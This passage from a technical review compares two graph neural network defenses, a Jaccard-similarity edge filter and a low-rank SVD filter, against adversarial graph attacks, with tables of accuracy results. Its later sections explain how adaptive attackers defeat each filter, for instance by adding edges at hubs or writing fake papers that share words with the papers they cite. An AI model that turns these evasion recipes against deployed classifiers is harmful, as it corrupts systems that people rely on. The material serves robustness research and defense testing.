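| Perceptron | 55.1% | 46.5% |
| GCN-SVD | 64.2% | 59.4% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 78.3% | 68.5% |
| Plain GCN | 80.4% | 68.1% |

Both filtered models are still more accurate than the perceptron, which ignores citations. On Cora, the citations add 25 points of accuracy, of which GCN-Jaccard keeps 23 and GCN-SVD only 9. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD keeps 13 of 22. An attack that lowered GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora by another ten points would make it less accurate than the perceptron.

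The other rows of the large table have no matching perceptron result for comparison. With 10% of papers labelled, a perceptron would probably score higher than 55.1% on Cora, so the 73.9% measured at rank 50 is a smaller improvement than it seems. A defender also can't use high clean accuracy to choose a filter, since Mujkanovic and colleagues found no general trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

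### Running time and memory

On small graphs, both filters take only seconds. Alchihabi and colleagues timed GCN-SVD on an attacked version of Cora at 65.0 seconds in total. The 1,000 rounds of training took 58.9 seconds, which leaves about six for the decomposition and the rest of the preparation. Pro-GNN, which repeats a slow low-rank step throughout training, took more than 18 hours.

On larger graphs, GCN-Jaccard needs more comparisons, about 1.2 million for ogbn-arxiv and about 62 million for ogbn-products. At the speed of the original code on Cora, these would take about 27 minutes and 24 hours, respectively, without parallel processing. The filtered graph is never larger than the original.

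GCN-SVD needs only the r leading components of the decomposition. Finding them takes time roughly proportional to r times the number of edges, whereas the time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The difficulty is in multiplying the components back together. The result has a weight for nearly every pair of nodes, so its size grows with the square of the number of nodes.

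The next table gives the memory needed to store a graph in three ways, at four bytes per weight. The edge list stores each edge twice, each time with two eight-byte node numbers. The last column covers only the 50 leading eigenvectors.

| Graph | Nodes | Edge list | Full low-rank matrix | Eigenvectors at rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, largest component | 2,485 | 0.2 MB | 25 MB | 0.5 MB |
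| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.8 MB | 1.6 GB | 3.9 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 47 MB | 115 GB | 34 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 2.5 GB | 24 TB | 490 MB |

Deng and colleagues report that GCN-SVD ran out of memory on both large graphs. The largest graphics card they used had 48 GB, less than half of what the matrix for ogbn-arxiv would occupy. Training also needs space for intermediate results, so memory can run out on much smaller graphs. On Pubmed, where the matrix takes up only 1.6 GB, the filter worked with a GCN but ran out of memory with GPRGNN.

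A program could avoid the full matrix. With the r leading eigenvectors as the columns of U and their eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, the approximation is UΛUᵀ, and its product with a feature matrix H is

$$A_rH = U\left(\Lambda\left(U^\top H\right)\right)$$

If the program multiplies from the innermost bracket outwards, it never has to store an n × n matrix. It can compute the degrees for the normalisation in the same way, by replacing H with a column of ones, and then add the self-loops separately. For ogbn-arxiv, this would reduce the storage for the filtered graph from 115 GB to about 34 MB. But this works only if the program uses the approximation unchanged. An implementation that sets negative or small weights to zero has to compute every weight first, though it can do so in blocks and store only the weights it keeps.

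## Results against attacks that ignore the filters

Wu et al. and Entezari et al. tested their filters only against local attacks. If the traces that the filters detect come from how those attacks search, a different kind of attack may not leave them. The usual test is Metattack, a global attack designed to lower accuracy over all unlabelled nodes (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*). Metattack is still a fixed attack, computed on an undefended model.

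### How Metattack chooses its edges

Nettack searches with the surrogate's weights held fixed. Metattack takes into account that the altered graph will change the weights, and treats the adjacency matrix as one more setting of the training procedure. Its strongest version, Meta-Self, first trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to guess the topics of the unlabelled papers. It then repeats these steps:

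1. Train the surrogate softmax(Â²XW) on the current graph, starting from random weights, for 100 steps of gradient descent.
2. Compute the trained surrogate's loss L on the unlabelled papers, using the guessed topics.
3. Differentiate L with respect to every entry of A, back through all 100 training steps. The result, called the meta-gradient, estimates how changing an edge would affect the loss after training.
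4. Add or delete the edge with the highest score, provided the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges.
5. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

The score for papers u and v is

$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{uv}}\,(1-2a_{uv})$$

where a_uv is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor reverses the sign for existing edges, since the attacker can only delete those. With 5% of edges changed, the GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs.

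Most of this damage comes from the trained weights. Zügner and Günnemann trained weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and on a copy with 25% of its edges changed, then tested both sets of weights on both graphs. The weights from the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one. The weights from the altered graph gave only about 50%, even on the clean graph. Metattack therefore depends on edges that cause the model to learn wrong associations between words and topics, whereas Nettack depends on false neighbours that outweigh a target's real ones.

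### Which traces Metattack shares with Nettack

Like Nettack, Metattack mostly adds edges. On Cora-ML, 81% of its changes were additions, and 88% of the added edges joined papers on different topics, close to the 86% expected by chance. By contrast, all the edges that Nettack added to Cora joined papers on different topics.

Connecting papers on different topics also explains little of Metattack's strength. Zügner and Günnemann compared it with DICE, a baseline that uses every paper's topic to delete random edges within topics and add random edges between them. With the same 5% budget on Cora-ML, DICE raised the GCN's error rate only to 18.0%.

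Metattack leaves only faint structural traces. Zhu and colleagues inferred from the formula for the meta-gradient that Metattack, like Nettack, prefers neighbours of low degree and increases the number of common neighbours. When Zügner and Günnemann measured the added edges, they found no clear difference from genuine ones in degree or betweenness, only a slight tendency to pick papers with few citations and papers that were far apart. The first tendency agrees with the inference, but the second does not, because papers that are far apart have no neighbours in common.

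Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced Pro-GNN in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* and found that Metattack left traces closer to those the two filters rely on. After the attack, linked nodes differed more in their features, the adjacency matrix had larger singular values, and its rank rose quickly. Deleting the edges the attack had added also lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones.

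The difference in features supports GCN-Jaccard, but the other two findings are weaker evidence for GCN-SVD than they seem. The squares of the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so any attack that adds more edges than it deletes must increase this sum. If Metattack adds and deletes edges in the same proportion on Cora as on Cora-ML, a 25% budget adds a net 780 or so edges, which raises the sum by 15% regardless of which papers the edges join.

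Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. The star with 25 leaves has rank 2, and one false edge between two leaves raises the rank to 4, even though a rank-2 approximation removes 92% of that edge's weight. A rapid rise in rank could therefore mean that the attack mostly adds small singular values, which the filter would discard.

### Accuracy under Metattack

Jin and colleagues also tested both filters. They used 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, and averaged the results of ten runs. They used the validation nodes to choose GCN-Jaccard's threshold from six values between 0.01 and 0.1, and GCN-SVD's rank from six values between 5 and 200. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained without any edges, which amounts to a perceptron.

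| Graph | Model | 5% budget | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Plain GCN | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 62.1 |
| Cora | GCN-Jaccard | 79.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Cora | GCN-SVD | 78.4 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 52.1 | 62.1 |
| Citeseer | Plain GCN | 70.9 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| Citeseer | GCN-Jaccard | 70.5 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
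| Citeseer | GCN-SVD | 68.8 | 68.9 | 63.3 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 63.8 |
| PolBlogs | Plain GCN | 73.1 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 51.8 |
| PolBlogs | GCN-SVD | 89.1 | 81.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| Pubmed | Plain GCN | 83.1 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| Pubmed | GCN-Jaccard | 86.4 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Pubmed | GCN-SVD | 83.4 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 84.1 |

GCN-Jaccard clearly helps on Cora and Pubmed, and its advantage over the plain GCN grows with the attack budget, reaching 13 points on Cora and 8 on Pubmed. This suggests that local attacks are not the only ones that connect nodes with low word overlap. But the filter only slows the decline. Between the clean graph and a 25% budget, GCN-Jaccard lost 21 points on Cora, compared with 36 for the plain GCN.

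GCN-SVD does well only on PolBlogs, where it beats the plain GCN by 16 points at a 5% budget and by more than 10 at 10%, but the advantage is gone by 25%. On Cora it stays within two points of the plain GCN up to a 20% budget, and on Citeseer it is worse than the plain GCN at three of the five budgets. Jin and colleagues attribute its rapid decline to the fact that it was designed for attacks on single nodes.

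The Citeseer results are weaker evidence than the others because the attack did little damage there. With a 5% budget, it lowered the plain GCN's accuracy by only 1.1 points, whereas Zügner and Günnemann measured a loss of 6.1 points on Citeseer with the same version of Metattack and the same budget. When an attack does little damage, a filter can lower accuracy more by deleting genuine edges than the attack did by adding false ones. This may explain why both filters fall below the plain GCN at 5%, but it doesn't explain why they do so again at 20%.

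On Pubmed, GCN-SVD is less accurate than the GCN without edges (last column) at every budget, including on the clean graph, where GCN-SVD reaches 83.4%. A defender would do better to discard the citations, even though GCN-SVD loses less than one point of accuracy between the clean graph and a 25% budget. GCN-Jaccard is worth using on Pubmed up to a 15% budget and on Cora up to 20%. At larger budgets, it is also less accurate than the GCN without edges.

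For Pubmed, Jin and colleagues also used an approximation of Metattack that takes less time and memory. In the failed reproduction from the GitHub thread, a user got 75% accuracy instead of 83% with GCN-Jaccard at a 25% budget. Jin and colleagues report 75.5% for the plain GCN in that setting, so the user's filter may have deleted hardly any edges.

Pro-GNN's results suggest that the attacked graphs contain more usable evidence of the attack than either filter extracts. Its training penalises large singular values and links between dissimilar nodes, and it shrinks all the singular values by a fixed amount instead of discarding the small ones. At a 25% budget on Cora, it reached 69.7% accuracy, nine points more than GCN-Jaccard. Without the penalty for dissimilar features, its accuracy fell to 56.5%, so on this graph the word features were more useful evidence of the attack than the singular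 values.

### Nettack on well-connected nodes, and random edges

Jin and colleagues repeated the Nettack test under conditions harder for the attacker, targeting only nodes with more than ten neighbours and allowing one to five changes per target, less than half its degree. They plotted the results and commented mainly on Pro-GNN, which at five changes on Citeseer was 23% more accurate than the plain GCN and 11% more accurate than the other defenses. If these are percentage points, neither filter gained more than about 12 points over the plain GCN. In the original experiments on Citeseer, GCN-Jaccard had gained 75 points and GCN-SVD 62.

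The tests are consistent with each other. Adding five false neighbours to a node with more than ten genuine ones does less damage than an attack with Nettack's usual budget, so a filter has less to recover. The large gains in the original papers therefore depend partly on a large attack budget.

Jin and colleagues also added random edges, up to doubling the total, and again report that Pro-GNN did best. Under the rough model of 18-word papers, GCN-Jaccard should cope well with this. If someone doubled Cora's 5,069 edges by adding random ones, a threshold of 0 would leave about 1,000 of the added edges, and a threshold of 0.03 would leave about 110.

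### A larger test in 2026

All these results date from 2020 or earlier. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reran seven local attacks under common conditions, in more than 453,000 training runs. It includes GCN-Jaccard but not GCN-SVD. For each of five random splits, it tunes every model on the clean graph, then selects 50 targets that the model classifies correctly: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and ten at random. The attacker may change one to five edges and chooses the changes using an undefended surrogate model.

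The next table shows the share of targets misclassified after one edge is changed, averaged over the seven attacks. The plain GCN averages are calculated from the benchmark's results for each attack.

| Graph | Setting | Plain GCN, % | GCN-Jaccard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Evasion | 26.7 | 20.8 |
| Cora | Poisoning | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Citeseer | Evasion | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| Citeseer | Poisoning | 29.9 | 26.7 |
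| Pubmed | Evasion | 30.6 | 28.5 |
| Pubmed | Poisoning | 30.3 | 29.0 |

The filter helps in every row, but by at most six percentage points. With five changed edges, GCN-Jaccard misclassified 50.9% of targets on average over both settings, while the plain GCN misclassified about 56% under poisoning. Nettack was the most effective attack on GCN-Jaccard, followed by GOttack, a newer method that searches only nodes in particular positions in the graph.

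This is a much smaller benefit than Wu and colleagues found, and the benchmark doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the choice of targets. Attacks rarely succeed on the ten best-connected nodes even without a defense, so a filter can do little for them. Tuning on clean graphs may also matter, because a higher threshold can only do harm there. Jin and colleagues tuned the filters on validation nodes from the attacked graph, where a higher threshold could improve accuracy.

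Neither point fully accounts for the result. Even with a threshold of 0, the filter deletes false edges between papers with no words in common, and it worked in 2019 because it deleted such edges. Either the benchmark's attacks more often linked the target to papers that shared a word with it, or the filter worked differently. A count of the false edges the filter removed would show which, but the benchmark doesn't report one.

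The benchmark's implementation of GCN-Jaccard calls for some caution. The benchmark leaves GCN-Jaccard out of its tests on Squirrel and Chameleon because of an implementation error. It also describes the filter backwards, with edges deleted when their similarity exceeds the threshold. This is probably just a mistake in the text, because a program that did this would delete most genuine edges and keep the attacker's, and should have done worse than the plain GCN.

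GNNGuard, which also compares features, did far better, misclassifying 5.5% of targets after one change and 17.6% after five. Feature similarity therefore still separates many false edges from genuine ones. As on Chameleon, these percentages don't include any accuracy GNNGuard loses by pruning the clean graph.

The closest relative of GCN-SVD in the benchmark is GARNET, a low-rank defense by Deng and colleagues. It misclassified 18.9% of targets after one change and 45.2% after five, somewhat fewer than GCN-Jaccard. L¹D-RND, a deliberately simple baseline attack, did well against GARNET. It decides at random whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add one, it connects the target to the node with the most neighbours in a random sample.

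L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on the plain GCN and on GCN-Jaccard, but the second most effective on GARNET. Two general reasons suggested in the benchmark are that links to hubs disturb averaging and that defenses are designed for more elaborate attacks. A more specific reason may be that a low-rank approximation preserves edges at hubs best, as in the star calculation, so an attack that favours hubs should lose less of its effect. The GARNET result is only indirect evidence about GCN-SVD, because GARNET doesn't train on the low-rank matrix itself, but it suggests that an attacker may get past a low-rank defense without knowing it is there.

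The benchmark doesn't test whether similarity filters work better with text embeddings than with lists of words. Its only graph with such embeddings is ogbn-arxiv, and its results there cover only undefended models. The benchmark's version of GCN-Jaccard would be of little use on that graph because it first converts each feature to 0 or 1. If nearly all the numbers in an embedding are non-zero, nearly all pairs of papers would look identical.

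### Adding new nodes

The attacks described so far change links between existing nodes. An attacker can also add fake nodes and link them to genuine ones, as Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) note in their review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*. The review lists NIPA, a global poisoning attack that does this. GANI, by Fang and colleagues, is a later example. In a citation graph, the attacker would publish fake papers that cite real ones, and would choose the words in the fake papers.

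Fake papers with many words weaken GCN-Jaccard even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. Suppose a fake paper contains words drawn at random from Cora's vocabulary and links to papers with 18 words each. If the fake paper also has 18 words, a threshold of 0 deletes about four in five of its links. If it has 100 words, it shares at least one word with about 72% of the papers it links to, and those links survive. A threshold of 0.03 would still delete 96% of the 100-word paper's links, because it would need four words in common with a paper to keep the link.

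For GCN-SVD, the number of links per fake paper matters more. A fake paper with three or four links to ordinary papers contributes little to the leading components, so the filter should remove most of the weight of those links. If a fake paper has 100 links, they form a star that alone has a singular value of 10. If that places the star among the leading components, the filter will preserve its links better than those of most genuine papers. An attacker who adds a single, heavily linked paper might get this result by accident, but one limited to a few links per fake paper can't.

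## Results against attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can search for changes that survive it, whereas a fixed attack gets past it only by accident. Entezari and colleagues, who proposed GCN-SVD, built such an attack on it and called it LowBlow. LowBlow did more damage than Nettack, but they argued that an observer could detect it.

### LowBlow

GCN-SVD keeps the components with large singular values, so LowBlow tries to put its changes there. It has four steps:

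1. Run Nettack on the target and compute δA, the difference between the altered and the original adjacency matrix.
2. Decompose δA into its singular values and vectors.
3. Choose a range of leading positions, somewhere among the first hundred, and replace the components of δA in those positions with the corresponding components of A.
4. Add the resulting matrix to A.

LowBlow treats the feature matrix in the same way. The next table gives the share of targets classified correctly, with GCN-SVD at rank 10.

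| Model and attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD, no attack | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GCN-SVD, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GCN-SVD, LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Plain GCN, LowBlow | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

GCN-SVD's score under LowBlow was half its score under Nettack on Citeseer and about 40% lower on the other two graphs. The filter still helped the GCN, but it did not always help t-PINE, the embedding method that had resisted Nettack on the citation graphs. Under LowBlow, filtering the graph lowered t-PINE's score from 0.55 to 0.29 on Citeseer and from 0.48 to 0.27 on Cora-ML.

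Step 3 does not really move Nettack's changes. In a direct attack, δA has only two non-zero singular values. LowBlow inserts only copies of components that A already contains, and step 4 doubles those components. If the range includes the first two positions, Nettack's false edges disappear. Otherwise, they remain unchanged alongside the doubled components. For a given range, LowBlow inserts the same components whichever paper the attacker targets.

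The change can also be large. Doubling a component with a singular value of 10 adds a matrix whose squared entries sum to 100, which is as much as changing 50 edges. Nettack's usual budget for an average Cora-ML paper is seven or eight edges.

Entezari and colleagues then applied Nettack's degree test to the attacked graph, which failed. Only the nodes with the most links had visibly changed in degree. To make the attack pass, they restricted it to edge changes that preserved the degree distribution. The attack then changed mainly the small singular values, as Nettack had. They concluded that GCN-SVD "successfully defends against unnoticeable adversarial attacks".

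This conclusion rests on a plot of singular values, without accuracy results for the restricted attack. It also rests on only one attack method, LowBlow. Other attacks on the leading components might pass the test that LowBlow failed.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also object that LowBlow produces a dense matrix with fractional weights, which nobody could create by adding and deleting citations. They call this a severe violation of their own threat model, in which the attacker can only change whole edges, up to a budget. Because LowBlow can make changes that a real attacker could not, its results are weak evidence of what someone limited to whole edges could do.

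### An adapted Nettack that does not target the filters

Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) tested both filters in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, but they adapted Nettack only to their own defense, which protects a GCN by choosing which papers to label. Their results therefore don't show how well either filter works against an attacker who adapts to it.

Two other rules for choosing which papers to label were compared with random labelling. StratDegree labels the 10% of papers in each class that have the most neighbours. GreedyCover chooses papers so that as many unlabelled papers as possible have labelled neighbours. The adapted Nettack avoids changes that would alter which papers these rules select. It does not avoid linking papers that share no words, or favour edges that a low-rank approximation would keep.

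They measured how many changes an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. On Citeseer, deleting edges between papers with no words in common raised this number when the labels were random, and raised it slightly under the other two rules.

Miller and colleagues ran the low-rank filter at rank 10, and it behaved differently. It helped with random labels, but this advantage disappeared under StratDegree or GreedyCover, where the filtered model was about as robust as an unfiltered GCN with random labels. Results on Cora were similar. The researchers suggest that hubs may already dominate the low-rank approximation, so that labelling them adds little new information, or that the filter may remove the local effects on which both rules depend. The protection from GCN-SVD can depend on which papers have labels, even if the attack stays the same.

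### How the 2022 study set up its attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues presented a much stronger test at NeurIPS 2022. They attacked seven defenses, including both filters, which they chose before running any experiments. Their attacker has full knowledge, including of the defense, and is limited only in how many edges it can change.

The experiments used the largest components of Cora and Citeseer, with five random splits and 10% of the papers for training. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges. Local attacks targeted 120 papers per split, 20 from each of six groups ranging from papers with one neighbour to papers with 15 to 25. For each target, the attack could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. The result for each setting is the strongest of several attacks.

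| Attack | How it chooses edges | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| FGA (fast gradient attack) | Computes the gradient once and changes the highest-ranked edges together | Local and global |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Gives each possible change a probability, improves the probabilities step by step, then draws sets of changes and keeps the best | Local and global |
| Metattack | Changes one edge at a time, using gradients through the whole of training | Global poisoning |
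| Meta-PGD | Works like PGD, but with gradients through the whole of training | Global poisoning |
| Nettack | Changes one edge at a time, using a linear surrogate | Local |
| Greedy brute force | Tries each single change at the target or its neighbours on the defended model and keeps the best | Local |

PGD and Meta-PGD can revise earlier choices, which Nettack and Metattack cannot. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues also used a loss that stops rewarding the attacker for pushing already misclassified papers further from their correct topic, since much of the budget can otherwise go to those papers. For local poisoning, they reused the edges found for evasion and retrained the model.

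Many defenses did badly with the settings their developers recommended, so each one was tuned for robustness without giving up clean accuracy, and the plain GCN was tuned too. The plain GCN, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD ended up with the same main settings: 64 hidden units and a dropout of 0.9, which sets 90% of the hidden values to zero at random during training. GCN-Jaccard kept a threshold of 0 and GCN-SVD kept a rank of 50. Differences between the three models should therefore come almost entirely from the filters.

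For global attacks, the relative area under the curve (RAUC) summarises robustness in one number. It measures the area between the curve of accuracy against attack budget and the accuracy of a perceptron, up to the point where the two cross. An RAUC of 0 means the model is no better than a perceptron, and an RAUC of 1 means perfect accuracy. Adaptive attacks lowered the area by 40% compared with fixed ones, averaged over all seven defenses and both local and global attacks.

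### GCN-Jaccard: choosing only from edges the filter keeps

Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to build a first version of the attacks that broke GCN-Jaccard. They restricted Nettack and the brute-force attack to candidate edges that the filter would keep. The gradient attacks needed no change because an edge that the filter deletes has no effect on the model, so its gradient is zero and the attack does not select it.

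They show the resulting accuracy only in plots, but describe the overall pattern. Under global attacks, almost half of the seven defenses did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference. The only two defenses they name as keeping an advantage in some settings are GRAND and one based on a soft median, so GCN-Jaccard is not among them. Under attacks on single targets, most defenses brought little or no gain.

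To see how the attacks had adapted, they examined the edges that the strongest attacks changed. The table gives averages for three of the models.

| Changed edges | Plain GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the papers they join, global | 1.98 | 2.10 | 19.9 |
| Neighbours of the papers they join, local | 4.26 | 4.33 | 19.9 |
| Share joining papers on the same topic, global | 2.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
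| Share joining papers on the same topic, local | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Jaccard similarity, global | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Jaccard similarity, local | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Share that are deletions, global | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share that are deletions, local | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Around 97% of the edges used against GCN-Jaccard join papers on different topics, about the same share as for a plain GCN. The filter did not force the attacker to use less harmful edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that Jaccard similarity is not suited to removing edges between topics.

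The similarity figures help explain why the adaptation was so easy. Two 18-word papers with one word in common have a similarity of 0.029, so the average of 0.037 for edges used against GCN-Jaccard corresponds to only slightly more than one shared word. Edges used against the plain GCN averaged 0.028. If the ones linking papers with a shared word were about as similar as those used against GCN-Jaccard, roughly three quarters of all the edges used against the plain GCN would have passed the filter without adaptation.

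If this is right, a strong attack should get most of its edges past the filter even if it ignores the filter. More recent results are consistent with this. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked Cora with Metattack and PGD, without adapting either to GCN-Jaccard, in *Exploiting Global Graph Homophily for Generalized Defense in Graph Neural Networks*, which proposes the defense Talos.

| Share of edges changed | Metattack, plain GCN | Metattack, GCN-Jaccard | PGD, plain GCN | PGD, GCN-Jaccard |
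|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| 15% | 64.2% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 71.9% | 72.4% |

The filter raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points against Metattack, but never by more than about half a point against PGD. PGD did less damage to the plain GCN at high budgets, so there was less to recover. But at a 25% budget, PGD still lowered the plain GCN's accuracy by 11 points, and the filter recovered almost none of that loss.

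Li and colleagues also compared the similarity scores of false and genuine edges after PGD had changed 25% of Cora's edges. The histogram for false edges lay entirely inside the one for genuine edges. If the histograms count edges, filtering at any similarity threshold would have deleted at least as many genuine edges as false ones.

### The same result on a larger graph

Cora and Citeseer are small, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested a version of GCN-Jaccard on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. That graph's features are continuous, so they replaced Jaccard similarity with cosine similarity.

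The graph has over 14 billion possible edges, too many for PGD to handle at once, so the attack used a variant that works on a random block of one million. After each step, this variant keeps the promising edges in the block and replaces the others with new random ones. It ran for 200 rounds, then for another 50 on the best block it had found. For poisoning, the model was retrained on the graph altered for evasion.

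The cosine filter gave some protection against the fixed attack, but under the adaptive attack it did slightly worse than a plain GCN. The experiment used only one random seed, so this small gap could be chance. The result is still evidence that the filter's advantage on a large graph can disappear once the attacker takes the filter into account.

### GCN-SVD: adding edges at hubs

GCN-SVD took longer to break, with the first version of the attack taking about three days. Nettack uses much of its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation then removes. Gradient attacks are difficult because a tiny change to the graph can alter the singular vectors considerably, which makes gradients computed through the decomposition unstable and unreliable for choosing which edges to change.

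Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the decomposition with a simpler formula during the search:

$$(A+\delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A\circ W$$

Here ∘ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry, and W contains scores, derived from the projection matrix P, that estimate how much of each edge would survive the filter. The formula assumes that the leading eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction after the attack. The researchers found this held in practice. They used the formula only to find the edges and measured accuracy with the real filter in place.

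The same scores improve the attacks that don't use gradients. The brute-force attack skips every edge with a score below 0.2. Nettack adds the logarithm of the score to its usual rating of an edge. In the earlier example of a hub with 25 leaves, an edge between the hub and a new paper scores 0.5 and an edge between two leaves scores 0.04. Nettack would choose the edge between the leaves only if that edge's usual rating were higher by more than ln(0.5/0.04) ≈ 2.5.

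Papers with high scores tend to have many neighbours, because well-connected papers contribute most to the leading components. The edges used against GCN-SVD joined papers with 19.9 neighbours on average, ten times the average in global attacks on the plain GCN.

On Cora, global attacks reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other, with budgets of 5% of edges for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. A budget of 2%, or about 100 edges, was enough to bring it below 24%. Guessing at random among Cora's seven topics would give about 14%. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, a GCN trained without any edges reached 62% on the same component, so ignoring every citation would have given much higher accuracy than GCN-SVD had under these attacks.

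Even FGA, which computes a single gradient and was weak against every other defense, worked well against GCN-SVD. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that the model's sensitivity to changes at hubs may explain the collapse. One likely reason is that GCN-SVD builds every paper's neighbours from the same 50 components, so a false edge that changes one of them can affect predictions throughout the graph. In a plain GCN, a false edge directly affects only predictions for nearby papers.

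These numbers apply to the later version of GCN-SVD at rank 50, since the study did not attack the original version at rank 10. The lower rank should remove more false edges between ordinary papers, but it would also make every paper depend on fewer components, which would still include the largest hubs.

### How well GCN-SVD does when the attack targets something else

Fixed attacks alone would not have revealed this collapse. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested defenses on graphs they had altered to attack other defenses. The next table gives the RAUC on Cora for global attacks designed against two other defenses, Pro-GNN and RGCN. RGCN represents each paper by a probability distribution instead of a fixed vector.

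| Model | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Both filters look slightly better than no defense in this test. But when the attack targeted GCN-SVD, the defense's RAUC fell below 0.02 in one of the global settings. Its developers could have tested it on a variety of attacked graphs and still concluded that it helped.

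Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. A defense that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. Their example is GCN-SVD, which would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed against it.

### Would the degree test stop these attacks?

The collapse of GCN-SVD does not contradict what Entezari and colleagues claimed about unnoticeable attacks, because the 2022 study did not apply Nettack's degree test. Mujkanovic and colleagues give several reasons for leaving it out:

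- The degree distribution is only one of many properties that could distinguish two graphs, and choosing it is arbitrary.
- It describes the whole graph and has no clear connection to the topics of individual papers.
- Zügner and Günnemann had found that enforcing the test hardly weakened their attack, so it amounts to an additional, weak defense.
- Most other work on attacks and defenses limits only the number of changed edges.

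The third reason is weaker for GCN-SVD than for other defenses. Zügner and Günnemann attacked undefended models, where the attacker has no particular need to add edges at well-connected papers. Their result doesn't show whether the test would hinder an attacker who has to add such edges to get past GCN-SVD.

The test's formula suggests that it would hinder these attackers less. The test uses the sum of the logarithms of the nodes' degrees, and adding an edge changes this sum by very different amounts depending on how many neighbours the two papers already have.

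| Neighbours of each paper before the new edge | Increase in the sum of logarithms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

An edge between two papers with 20 neighbours changes the sum about an eighth as much as an edge between two papers with two neighbours. An attacker could therefore add many more edges between hubs before failing the test. LowBlow mainly affected hubs and still failed the test, but it wasn't limited to a small number of whole edges. This is only a calculation, and neither group tested attacks that add whole edges at hubs and also pass the degree test.

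The attacks on GCN-SVD departed from the pattern that inspired the filter. With 7.5% of edges changed, they altered the large singular values more than attacks on a plain GCN did, and the small ones less. But on Cora and Citeseer, FGA and PGD attacks on the plain GCN also changed the large values. Changes in the small singular values are therefore not a general sign of an effective attack, even on an undefended model.

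Mujkanovic and colleagues also object to relying on noticeability because a defender usually has only the current graph. Without the original graph, or some idea of what its singular values should look like, it is unclear how the defender could tell that the large ones have changed. The degree test has the same problem, because it compares the graph before and after the attack.

### Writing fake papers that pass the filter

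An attacker who can add new nodes can also evade GCN-Jaccard by choosing words for a fake paper that match the papers it will cite. With a threshold of 0, sharing one word with a cited paper is enough for the filter to keep the citation. A fake paper that cites 20 papers would need at most 20 shared words, and fewer if some of them occur in several of the cited papers. The rest of its words could be typical of another topic.

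A higher threshold makes this harder. If the fake paper has 40 words and each paper it cites has 18, it needs two words in common with each at a threshold of 0.03, and six at a threshold of 0.1. Sharing six is easy if the fake paper has only one or two links, since its other words can still belong to the wrong topic. Sharing six with each of 20 papers that have few words in common with each other may be impossible.

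For GCN-SVD, the attacker can plan the number of links instead of the words. If the smallest singular value that the filter keeps is 5, a fake paper needs more than 25 links for the star they form to have a larger singular value on its own. An attacker who knows the rank can work out this number and give one fake paper all the links instead of spreading them over several. These calculations show what would pass each filter, but not how many predictions the fake papers would change.

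### How much the attacker has to know

Full knowledge is a strong assumption, but Mujkanovic and colleagues defend it as a way to find a model's weaknesses before someone else does. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have a weakness that a less informed attacker could find.

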